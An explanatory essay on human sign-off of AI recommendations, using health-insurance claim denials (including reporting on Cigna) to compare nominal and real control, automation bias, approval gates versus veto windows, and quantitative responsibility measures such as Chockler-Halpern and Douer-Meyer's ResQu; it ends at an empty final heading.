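# Who is in control when an AI recommends, a firm deploys and a person approves

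## Who does what when an AI recommends, a firm deploys and a person approves

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people with the authority to change or stop what it does. In one common form, the sign-off, an AI system recommends a decision that takes effect only if a person agrees. Health insurers handle some claims this way, and hospitals and border police have similar arrangements. The organisation that installs the system chooses its settings and decides how long the person may take to sign. Engineers were studying how people and machines share decisions well before modern AI, and psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have since joined them. They disagree about what control is, and therefore about which party has it.

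### The parties and what each can change

The arrangement involves four parties. The *recommender* is the AI system that proposes a decision. The *supplier* is the company that builds the system and provides it to others. The *deploying firm* uses the system under its own authority and sets the terms of its use. The *approver* is the person whose agreement the decision needs, or who may object before it takes effect.

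Suppose a health insurer buys an AI system and runs 1,000 claims through it. The system recommends denying 300 of them, and 60 of those recommendations are wrong because the patient's policy covers the treatment. A doctor on the insurer's staff must approve each denial before the letter goes out. The insurer pays the other 700 claims without a doctor seeing them.

| Party | In the invented example | What it can change |
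|---|---|---|
| Recommender | The AI system | Which claims reach the doctor, but not the terms on which it runs |
| Supplier | The company that built the system | The model, its updates and what its output shows |
| Deploying firm | The insurer | The threshold for recommending a denial, the kinds of claim the system handles, the doctor's caseload and the time for each file |
| Approver | The doctor | One denial at a time |

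These powers differ widely in reach. For example, in 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and its partner, The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A Cigna program flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases.

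Others in the company made the larger choices. In 2014 Cigna officials added a single nerve test to the list after estimating that Cigna would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. The program was a matching rule, far simpler than a current AI model, and Cigna had built it in-house, so the supplier and the deploying firm were the same company. Even so, editing the list affected far more claims than signing one denial.

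The deploying firm also sets how much time the approver has. According to later reporting by the same newsrooms, republished by the US doctors' group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for a request for advance approval. A former employee recalled medical directors complaining that they could not do the cases well at that speed. A doctor would need 20 hours to handle the invented insurer's 300 denials at four minutes each, compared with six minutes at 1.2 seconds each.

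Sometimes another party, such as a public agency, sets the terms. Since January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private technology companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. The company earns a share of the savings from valid refusals and forfeits the payment if an appeal overturns one. CMS audits the companies and can cut their pay for inaccurate decisions. The clinician therefore works at a company with a financial stake in the decision, under incentives that a public agency designed. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six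 companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, even though a clinician must review every refusal.

### Control apart from causation, responsibility and liability

A person can help cause a decision and have very little control over it. According to ProPublica, Cigna's bulk denials needed a doctor's signature, so each signature helped cause a denial. But a doctor who never opened the file had no way to tell a sound denial from a mistaken one.

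A person can also be morally responsible, meaning that they deserve blame or praise, for something they could not control at the time. Suppose that the doctor at the invented insurer took the job for the bonus, knowing that it allowed two seconds per file, and months later cannot spot a wrong denial. The doctor may still deserve some blame for the earlier choice, much as a driver does who sets out exhausted and falls asleep at the wheel.

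Partly self-driving cars offer the clearest case of legal liability, the duty to answer in law for a harm. The law typically still requires these cars to have a human driver. In studies cited in *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019), drivers needed around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Many emergencies are over by then. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to ensure that a specific person will be liable after an accident.

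### Nominal control, real control and automation bias

An approver has *nominal control* when they are formally able to approve, refuse or stop, whatever effect this has in practice. They have *real control* when they have effective power over the decision. Wagner calls a system with only nominal control "quasi-automation", where people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated process.

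In one of Wagner's examples, software estimates the probability that an air passenger belongs to some criminal group, and police officers choose whom to stop and search. The officers may in theory ignore the output, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate the software. The evidence for this is rather thin, since it comes from conversations with people who know the work. Time pressure is better documented. According to the EU border agency Frontex, a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

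*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the layer in which people and an AI system do a task from the layer in which people monitor that work and intervene. Organisational rules, including how much time is allowed for review, shape both layers. The paper warns that poor design creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

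More time would not solve the problem in every case, because people sometimes follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it. This tendency is called *automation bias*. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured it in *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. On six occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Participants followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one person never did. Skitka calls these commission errors. The aided group also made more omission errors, which are failures to notice a problem that the aid has not announced. They missed an average of 2.44 out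 of six such events, compared with 0.18 in the group without an aid.

The users followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It gave correct directions 94 per cent of the time, and they put the figure at about 82 per cent, so exaggerated faith in the machine does not explain the result. Overall, they did better than the unaided group, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84. An insurer that looked only at total accuracy could see a similar improvement and miss that its doctors were failing on the claims it needed them for.

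Students steering a joystick for course credit are in a very different situation from doctors reading files, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the tendency itself seems to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in decisions that people make with current AI tools, including medical diagnosis. It also reports that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far users are accountable for the result.

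### Approval gates and veto windows

Descriptions of these arrangements usually place a person "in the loop" or "on the loop", but the phrases mean different things in different fields. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the causal relation between a person and a decision process.

- H is *in the loop* if P cannot produce an effective decision without a contribution from H.
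- H is *on the loop* if P produces a decision by default, meaning whenever nobody outside the process steps in, but H can intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself.

An approver is in the loop when there is an *approval gate*, meaning the system can't act until a person agrees, and on the loop when there is a *veto window*, meaning the system acts unless a person stops it.

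The difference between an approval gate and a veto window is clearest when the approver is away. Suppose the doctor at the invented insurer falls ill for a week. With an approval gate, 300 denials wait in a queue, whereas with a veto window all 300 take effect, including the 60 wrong ones. But if the doctor is at work and not paying attention, 60 patients are wrongly denied under either design, because the doctor approves all 300 denials at the gate or vetoes none during the window.

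Engineers have long had a scale for such arrangements. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people steer underwater vehicles from a distance. The version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, an approval gate, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, a veto window, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, because the human is no longer necessary for the decision, although on the scale it is just one more increment of machine authority.

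A person's role also depends on which part of the process one considers. The invented doctor is in the loop for denials but has no role in payments. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

On-the-loop intervention can come at three times. *Synchronous* intervention reaches a decision before it takes effect, as when a doctor stops a denial before the letter goes out. A doctor who reviews the day's denials in the evening still intervenes synchronously, provided the letters wait until morning. *Asynchronous* intervention comes afterwards. A medical officer who audits last month's denials and raises the threshold will change next month's decisions, but the claimants whose cases were audited have already received their answers. *Anticipatory*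 intervention comes beforehand, as when the insurer bars the system from recommending denial of any cancer treatment. This is *advance control*, which trading firms also exercise when they set limits on their algorithms. Baum and Laux distinguish it from ordinary design because someone fits the limits to a particular use, and can inspect the results and revise the limits while the system is in service.

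Only synchronous intervention can change the outcome of a particular claim once the system has produced it. But of the three, it is also the first to weaken under a heavy caseload, whereas a limit set in advance covers every claim without anyone having to notice anything.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the approver could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A doctor who reads the patient's record before looking at the recommendation could have, but a doctor who knows the patient only through the system's own summary could not, and is badly placed to catch an error in that summary. Both doctors may have the same power to refuse. Baum and Laux treat this independence as a matter of degree and leave open how to measure it.

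Baum and Laux also hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies their scheme, concludes that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. This seems too strict for a doctor who reads every file carefully before signing. Baum and Laux can accept that case, since they allow one person to be both in the loop and on the loop, though they warn that someone who has to keep a process moving may lose the distance needed to judge it. Whether the law treats a routine signature as a human decision is a separate question.

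So the causal definitions identify who has the power to refuse, but they don't measure how useful that power is. Under these definitions, a doctor who signs all 300 denials unread has the same power as one who studies all 300. Using the power often isn't enough either. If 60 of the 300 denials are wrong, a doctor who refused 60 at random would, on average, reverse 12 wrong denials and 48 correct ones. Control therefore requires something more than a formal power to refuse.

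## Control as making a difference to the outcome

On the simplest account, a party controls a decision to the extent that the outcome depends on what that party does. The doctor at the invented insurer controls a denial if the insurer would have paid had the doctor refused to sign. Researchers have two main numerical measures of this dependence, one from computer science for single past events and one from engineering for long runs of decisions that a person and a machine make together.

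### Counterfactual dependence and pivotality

Philosophers call this kind of dependence *counterfactual*, because it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. In the simplest version, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when there is more than enough to bring B about. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. The candidate would still have won with one vote fewer, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. By the same test, her throw didn't cause the bottle to break, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

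Their remedy is to ask how much else would have to change before the outcome hung on the one act. A person's *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the person's act decisive, or *pivotal*. In a 6–5 vote each of the six winning voters is already pivotal, so N is 0 and each scores 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides first, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote each would score 1/501. Someone who voted for the loser did not cause the victory and scores 0.

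Suppose the invented insurer has three doctors vote on each denial and follows the majority. After a unanimous vote to deny, each doctor scores 1/2, because one colleague would have to switch before that doctor's vote could change the outcome. A lone doctor at an approval gate scores 1 for every denial, since withholding the signature would have stopped it. A doctor who lets a veto window lapse also scores 1. So does the recommender, because the claim would never have come up for denial without its recommendation. Several parties can each score 1 for the same decision, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total.

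The measure can therefore give a high score to someone whose control is only nominal. Cigna's doctors would score 1 for each bulk denial that needed their signature. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately with a *degree of blame*, the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they believed when they acted. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, a doctor who signs a denial unread, knowing that one in five is wrong, has a degree of blame of 0.2 for a wrongful denial. Neither number is enough to determine who is morally at fault, since both leave out the person's intentions and what else they could have done.

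The answer also depends on which factors go into the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused a lung cancer. By the same reasoning, if a model of a denied claim includes only the recommendation and the signature, it cannot show that the insurer's threshold was a cause. Halpern counts this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people then have to argue openly about which model describes the world better.

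The pivotality measure works reasonably well for an inquiry into one denied claim, because the investigator can usually establish who did what. It is less useful for judging an arrangement that will handle thousands of claims. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) object that the measure applies to a known set of actions with a known result. A designer wants to know how much a person will contribute on average across future cases, in which both person and machine will sometimes make mistakes. Douer and Meyer add that people and machines mostly do interdependent jobs, and that in most cases neither can simply replace the other.

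### The approver's share over many decisions

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, base their own measure on prediction. At the invented insurer, it would depend on how well an outsider could guess the outcome of each claim from the recommendation. If the recommendation always reveals the outcome, the doctor has added nothing, and if it doesn't help at all, the doctor must have decided every outcome.

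To put a number on the guesswork they use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The surprise of seeing an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), which comes to 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and 0 for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

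H(X) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because a person who always guesses heads will nearly always be right.

Let Y be the recommendation and X the final decision. H(X) is then the outsider's uncertainty about a decision before learning anything about the claim. The *conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows the recommendation. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else inside the system adds noise, so whatever uncertainty remains must come from the person. Dividing it by the total gives the person's share:

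Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share runs from 0, where the recommendation fully determines the decision, to 1, where the decision is independent of the recommendation. Douer and Meyer call it comparative causal responsibility and propose it as a measure of how meaningful a person's involvement is.

Take a doctor who reverses 60 of the 300 recommended denials. The insurer then denies 240 of its 1,000 claims, or 24 per cent, which gives

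H(X) = 0.24 × log₂(1/0.24) + 0.76 × log₂(1/0.76) ≈ 0.795 bits.

The recommendation leaves no uncertainty about the 700 claims the system passed for payment. The doctor denies 80 per cent of the other 300 and pays 20 per cent, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty per claim. The average over all 1,000 claims is 0.3 × 0.722, or 0.217 bits, and 0.217 divided by 0.795 is 0.27. The table gives the results for other doctors.

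| What the doctor does | Claims denied | Uncertainty before knowing the recommendation (bits) | Uncertainty after (bits) | Resp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs all 300 denials | 300 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 3 | 297 | 0.878 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| Reverses the 60 wrong ones | 240 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.27 |
| Reverses 60 at random | 240 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.27 |
| Tosses a coin on each of the 300 | about 150 | 0.610 | 0.300 | 0.49 |
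| Tosses a coin on all 1,000 claims | about 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score generally rises with the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that an approver changes or rejects, but it also depends on the claims that the approver never sees. If the doctor tossed a coin for each of the 300 denials, the score would be only 0.49, because the insurer pays the other 700 claims without asking the doctor. To reach 1 by tossing coins, the doctor would also need power over those payments.

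### What the score misses

The formula does not account for which claims the policy covered, so a doctor who reverses the 60 wrong denials scores the same as one who reverses 60 at random, even though the random reversals leave most of the wrong denials in place. Random reversals change outcomes, but they are not control, since they are not based on any reason for paying or refusing a claim.

A doctor with power over all 1,000 claims who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because the recommendation would predict each decision perfectly. A doctor who rejected all 300 recommended denials would get no score, because the insurer would then pay every claim and the formula would divide zero by zero. Both cases are unlikely in practice, but they suggest that the ratio measures how far a person departs unpredictably from the recommendation, which is only a stand-in for influence.

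The predictions Douer and Meyer draw from the model assume a rational approver who knows the system's error rates and tries to get the best results. Such a person would not reverse recommendations at random, so the objection about random reversals applies mainly when someone computes the score from records of what approvers actually did.

A faultless system makes the score misleading even when the approver is rational. A doctor who carefully read every file would never find a denial to reverse and would score 0, the same as a doctor who never opened a file, even though the careful doctor could have stopped an error if there had been one. The score measures only what approvers change, so finding out whether they have an ability they seldom use requires a different kind of test.

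*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case close to this one, in the control room of an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and signals that a full tank is empty. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, mostly in ruined milk. Climbing up to look inside a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels, because it delays production by 15 minutes.

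The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time, whereas operators estimated that they could tell unaided whether a tank was full about 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator believes the tank is full, the chance that it is empty is almost 99.8 per cent. Checking then costs about 748 shekels on average, and obeying costs about 11. The best operator therefore always obeys the alert and scores 0.

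The researchers then asked five employees about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct and that the operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the operator fully responsible. Five people at one factory are not much evidence about how managers judge their staff, but the supervisor did have a reason. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The model doesn't include calling, only obeying or climbing up to look. On the factory's figures, a call would have justified spending about 11 shekels' worth of everyone's time if the operator already had doubts, and almost none otherwise.

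### When the system outperforms the approver

Douer and Meyer work out their predictions for an autonomous weapon that identifies targets and involves an operator before it fires. They describe the skill of both operator and machine by *sensitivity*, the average distance between how real targets and lookalikes appear to them, in standard deviations. An operator or machine with a sensitivity of 1 and no bias towards either answer is right about 69 per cent of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3, likewise unbiased, is right about 87 per cent of the time.

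They prove that, if operator and machine weigh errors the same way, a rational operator's share falls whenever the machine improves and rises whenever the operator improves. In their numerical example, the share drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero at three times the operator's sensitivity. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is between 40 and 60 per cent if both are good and between 60 and 80 per cent if both are poor, since a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see.

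A deploying firm that buys a better recommender can reduce its approver's share in determining the outcome to almost nothing without taking away any of the approver's powers. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They think designers will have to choose between giving up the human role and limiting what the machines do, and that a compromise risks employing people merely to satisfy a rule.

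This follows if control means average influence, but an average can leave out what matters most about an approver, because the formula counts every decision equally, whatever is at stake. The doctor who reverses three denials still scores 0.03 even if those reversals kept three patients from losing cancer treatment.

The person's share falls less when the person and the machine have different goals. In the weapon example, an operator with a third of the machine's sensitivity has a share of less than 10 per cent when both have similar thresholds for firing. If their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, the share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent, because the operator relies less on a machine with different goals, even if it is more sensitive. Similarly, if an insurer set a low threshold for denials to save money, a doctor who cared more about patients would have good reason to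 overrule the system often, however accurate it was.

Douer and Meyer also find that an approval gate and a veto window can produce the same score. In both, the person sees the same information and has the last word. This is hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's view that moving from a gate to a window is a change in kind. The disagreement comes largely from what each leaves out. Douer and Meyer's calculation ignores time and assumes an approver who is always present and attentive, so it cannot account for the week when the doctor is ill.

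### Two experiments on measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested how well the model predicts what people do. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be sure. A red or green light showed an automated classifier's verdict. Forty per cent of the items were defective. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

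The researchers varied the overlap so that half of the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half 2.3. Every student worked with a poor classifier (sensitivity 1) and a good one (sensitivity 2.3). The students did 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice. Afterwards they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

A second experiment had 30 new students, all with a sensitivity of 1, and two good classifiers. One classifier gave errors the same weight as the students did. The other had a much lower threshold for classifying an item as defective, so it caught 99.6 per cent of the defects but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items.

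| Experiment | Student | Classifier | Share the model predicts | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Strong | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Good, same bar | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Good, much lower bar | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the average measured share had a correlation of 0.98 with the prediction. The model also correctly predicted the surprising result that weak students took on far more of the decision when the good classifier had a different bar. But a correlation shows only that the numbers rise and fall together. In both experiments, when weak students used a good classifier with the same bar as their own, their share was more than three times the model's recommended value.

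These students overestimated their own ability relative to the machine's. In the first experiment, they and the good classifier together achieved a sensitivity of 2.0, while the classifier alone achieved 2.3. For an unbiased judge, those sensitivities correspond to about 84 and 87 correct answers in 100. The students would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. By the measure, they had more influence than they should have had, and this made their decisions worse.

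Skitka's participants made the opposite mistake and relied too much on their aid. The two results are compatible because Skitka's students had reliable instruments to check, whereas the weak inspectors had only their own poor judgement of rectangles. In both studies, people misjudged how much to trust each source. A firm therefore cannot assume that its approvers will rely too much on the machine, and a high override rate may be a sign that they are overconfident.

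The students' sense of their own responsibility was fairly accurate. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured share across the six conditions, though statistical analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on how much the students had actually contributed. Their ratings of how responsible another person would be in the same position closely matched the pattern of their ratings of themselves, unlike the split between operator and managers at the cheese factory. The students were mostly young engineers who got feedback after every trial, whereas an approver at an insurer may wait months to learn that a denial was wrong, or may never find out.

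### Judging a single decision afterwards

Resp cannot be computed for one past decision, because a single decision doesn't show how often each outcome occurs. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for such cases. The first compares three estimates of the probability that an alert is genuine, based on the alert alone, the person's own evidence alone, and both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the one based on the person's own evidence, the larger the person's share of the information behind the decision. The second measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, given the combined estimate and how serious each kind of error would be.

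In the paper's example, a system raises an alert and the person sees strong evidence that it is false. The probability of a real problem is 72 per cent given the alert alone, 1 per cent given the person's evidence alone and 8 per cent given both. The person's share of the information is 79 per cent. Dismissing the alert gets the top score for reasonableness, even though the problem turns out to be real, which happens in 8 per cent of such cases.

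In the example of the invented insurer, the information measure distinguishes between two doctors who both score 1 for pivotality. A doctor who signs without reading the file has no evidence except the recommendation, so their share is 0. A doctor who reads the file, finds clear grounds for refusal and signs can have a large share, even though they agree with the system. This measure is much closer than pivotality to what people mean by real control, but it is hard to apply. An investigator would need to know the system's error rates and how strongly the file supported each decision. The calculation also assumes that the doctor combined the file and the recommendation as well as possible.

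*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead compares the outcome with the decision a person would have made alone. It criticizes existing causal measures because they tend to assign the most blame to whoever contributes most. In the system it considers, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If a person working alone would have avoided an error, the paper assigns responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. Dividing responsibility only between the recommender and the approver would leave out that designer. But the reasoning assumes that asking the person would have prevented the error, and Skitka's experiment gives reason to doubt that people decide as well when shown a wrong recommendation as they would without one.

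### Stable conditions and fixed thresholds

The ResQu model requires stable conditions, so that the frequencies in past records still hold for the next case. Learning and fatigue disrupt this stability, as would a supplier update that changed which claims the system flags. Douer and Meyer suggest recomputing the score at different times to see whether it settles. Their predictions also require the approver to know how accurate the system is and to have evidence independent of the system's. A doctor who reads only the system's summary of a file lacks that independent evidence.

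The need for stability also means that the score can miss the deploying firm's control. Entropy measures variation, so a threshold the firm sets once and keeps all year adds nothing to either entropy in the formula, even though the firm may have decided more than anyone else by setting it. A score based only on decisions made after Cigna added the nerve test to its list would divide the credit between the program and the doctors and give none to Cigna.

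Changing the threshold can make the approver look more powerful. Suppose the invented insurer lowers its threshold, so that the system recommends 500 denials instead of 300, and the doctor still reverses one in five. The doctor's score rises from 0.27 to 0.37. The number of patients denied also rises, from 240 to 400, and the 160 extra denials result from a choice the doctor had no part in.

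## The right to decide and effective power over the decision

Economists have studied approval mainly inside firms, where bosses sign off on proposals from people who are better informed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. An approver with only formal authority has nominal control. In their model, a competent boss who is free to refuse can end up in this position by making sensible choices about what to check.

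### Why an uninformed boss signs

In the model, a boss employs a subordinate to find a project. There are at least three possible projects, which look alike at first, and some would turn out so badly that neither person would choose one without knowing more. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. Each puts effort into learning what the projects are worth. More effort raises the chance of learning what every project is worth, but someone who fails learns nothing. The subordinate then recommends a project, and the boss chooses that one, another one or none.

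The interests of the boss and the subordinate overlap only partly, since the subordinate may prefer a project that is easier to carry out or better for their own career. Aghion and Tirole call this overlap *congruence*. If the boss's favourite project is worth B to the boss, the subordinate's favourite is worth aB to the boss on average, where a is the congruence and is above 0 and at most 1.

An informed boss picks the best project and overrules the subordinate if necessary. An uninformed boss gets nothing by refusing, risks disaster by choosing without information, and gains aB on average by signing the subordinate's proposal. The uninformed boss therefore signs, and the subordinate has real authority over that decision.

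Let E be the chance that the boss is informed, e the chance that the subordinate is, and g(E) the cost to the boss of learning. The boss's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases in which the boss knows enough to choose. The second covers those in which only the subordinate knows and the boss signs. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. A small increase in E changes the payoff at the rate

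B(1 − ea) − g′(E)

where g′(E) is the marginal cost, the cost of a little more learning. The boss does best to stop learning when this reaches zero. That point comes sooner if the subordinate is well informed and wants much the same thing, or if the boss's time is scarce.

Aghion and Tirole note an exception when some proposals would seriously harm the boss and the subordinate has evidence that the boss can easily verify. The boss can then refuse to sign until the evidence rules those proposals out. A doctor at an insurer could do something similar by insisting that every recommended denial quote the policy clause and the page of the medical record behind it. The doctor could then check two passages instead of a whole file, if the insurer let doctors send back incomplete recommendations.

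### Better recommendations and less checking

When the model is applied to a sign-off, the approver is the boss and the AI system is the subordinate. Many AI systems give an answer in every case, so the simplest approach is to set e at 1 and let a reflect the system's mistakes. At the invented insurer, 240 of the 300 recommended denials are right. If signing a wrong denial is worth nothing to the doctor, a is 0.8 and the gain from learning more, not counting the effort it takes, is 0.2B. If the supplier then improves the system until only 6 of 300 recommended denials are wrong, a rises to 0.98 and the gain falls to 0.02B, a tenth of what it was.

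At four minutes per file, a doctor using the first system reads for 20 minutes for every error found, compared with three hours and 20 minutes, or 50 files, with the better system.

How far checking falls depends on the cost of learning. The table is based on an assumed marginal cost of 0.4B × E.

| | 60 of 300 recommendations wrong | 6 of 300 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence, a | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Gain from learning more, before its cost | 0.2B | 0.02B |
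| Chance that the doctor learns whether a denial is right, E | 50% | 5% |
| Wrong denials the doctor catches | 30 | 0.3 |
| Wrong denials the doctor signs | 30 | 5.7 |

Patients are better off with the more accurate system, even though the doctor has almost stopped contributing. Careless approval is rational here and does fairly little damage while the system stays accurate, but that accuracy may not last. If a faulty update brought back the 60 errors and the doctor kept checking at the new rate, 57 wrong denials would go out instead of 30.

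B is also what a right decision is worth to the doctor, which may be far less than what it is worth to the patient. A doctor who never hears what happened to the patient, and whose pay doesn't depend on it, has little reason to read carefully even when the system is poor.

Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a boss who must divide attention among proposals from many subordinates. On the assumptions in the table, doubling the first doctor's caseload to 600 denials, 120 of them wrong, would cut E from 50 to 25 per cent. The doctor would still catch 30 wrong denials but now sign the other 90.

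Adding a second doctor may not help. When several bosses split the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate and may hope that another will do it. Suppose two doctors review each of the original 300 denials and each gets half of B. Under the same assumption about effort, each doctor has a 20 per cent chance of being informed, and the chance that at least one is informed is 36 per cent, down from 50 per cent with a single doctor. Aghion and Tirole show that this result depends on how much effort learning takes. If a first look takes little effort and further study takes a great deal, additional reviewers improve the check.

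Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will soon be obsolete, so every day of investigation costs the boss a day of sales. The less time the product has left, the less the boss should investigate, and if congruence is high enough, the boss should approve without investigating at all. Requests for advance approval of medical care are often urgent too, but the patient bears much of the harm from waiting.

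The model can also describe a veto window. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who may start a project without permission and a boss who can stop it later, though doing so is a burden. The boss then stops the project only when its failings outweigh that burden. A firm that makes vetoes laborious will therefore get fewer of them, even from approvers who have noticed the mistake.

### Where an AI system differs from a subordinate

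A subordinate in the model wants private benefits, such as an easier job or a promotion. An AI system that scores insurance claims may not have any. When its recommendations differ from what an informed doctor would choose, the cause may be error, or the supplier or insurer may have built the system to serve other aims. The number a combines these causes, although they need different remedies.

One of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for leaving bosses overworked is weaker when the subordinate is an AI system. In their model, the best-run firm always gives its bosses more subordinates than they can properly supervise. A busy boss overrules less, so subordinates have more reason to look for good projects. An AI system does not study a claim less carefully because a doctor may overrule it, so an insurer gets no such benefit from overloading its doctors.

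The incentive problem can also arise among employees. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes an economic model in which a firm may keep decisions with its employees even when AI performs better, because handing those decisions to AI would give them less reason to develop their own judgement.

An approver also has fewer options than the boss in the model, which affects whether blind approval is rational. If a doctor refuses to sign a denial, the insurer pays the claim, whereas the boss's alternative is to choose at random among unknown projects. If 80 per cent of the recommended denials are right, a doctor who has read nothing does better to sign than to refuse only if a wrongful denial is less than four times as bad as a wrongful payment. If 98 per cent are right, the threshold rises to 49 times. A doctor who thought it ten times worse to refuse a patient needed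 treatment than to pay for unnecessary treatment should therefore reject every unread denial from the weaker system and sign every one from the better system.

The largest difference is the deploying firm's influence over the approver. Aghion and Tirole's boss decides how much effort to spend on learning and, in the extended model, how many subordinates to take on. The approver at an insurer controls much less of this. The insurer sets the caseload, and therefore how hard it is to attend to each case, and it influences B through pay and discipline. It also changes a when it moves the threshold for a recommendation. In these respects the approver is a subordinate too, and the firm may hold real authority over the decisions even when neither the AI system nor anyone in management decides a particular case.

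### The cost of a review at Cigna

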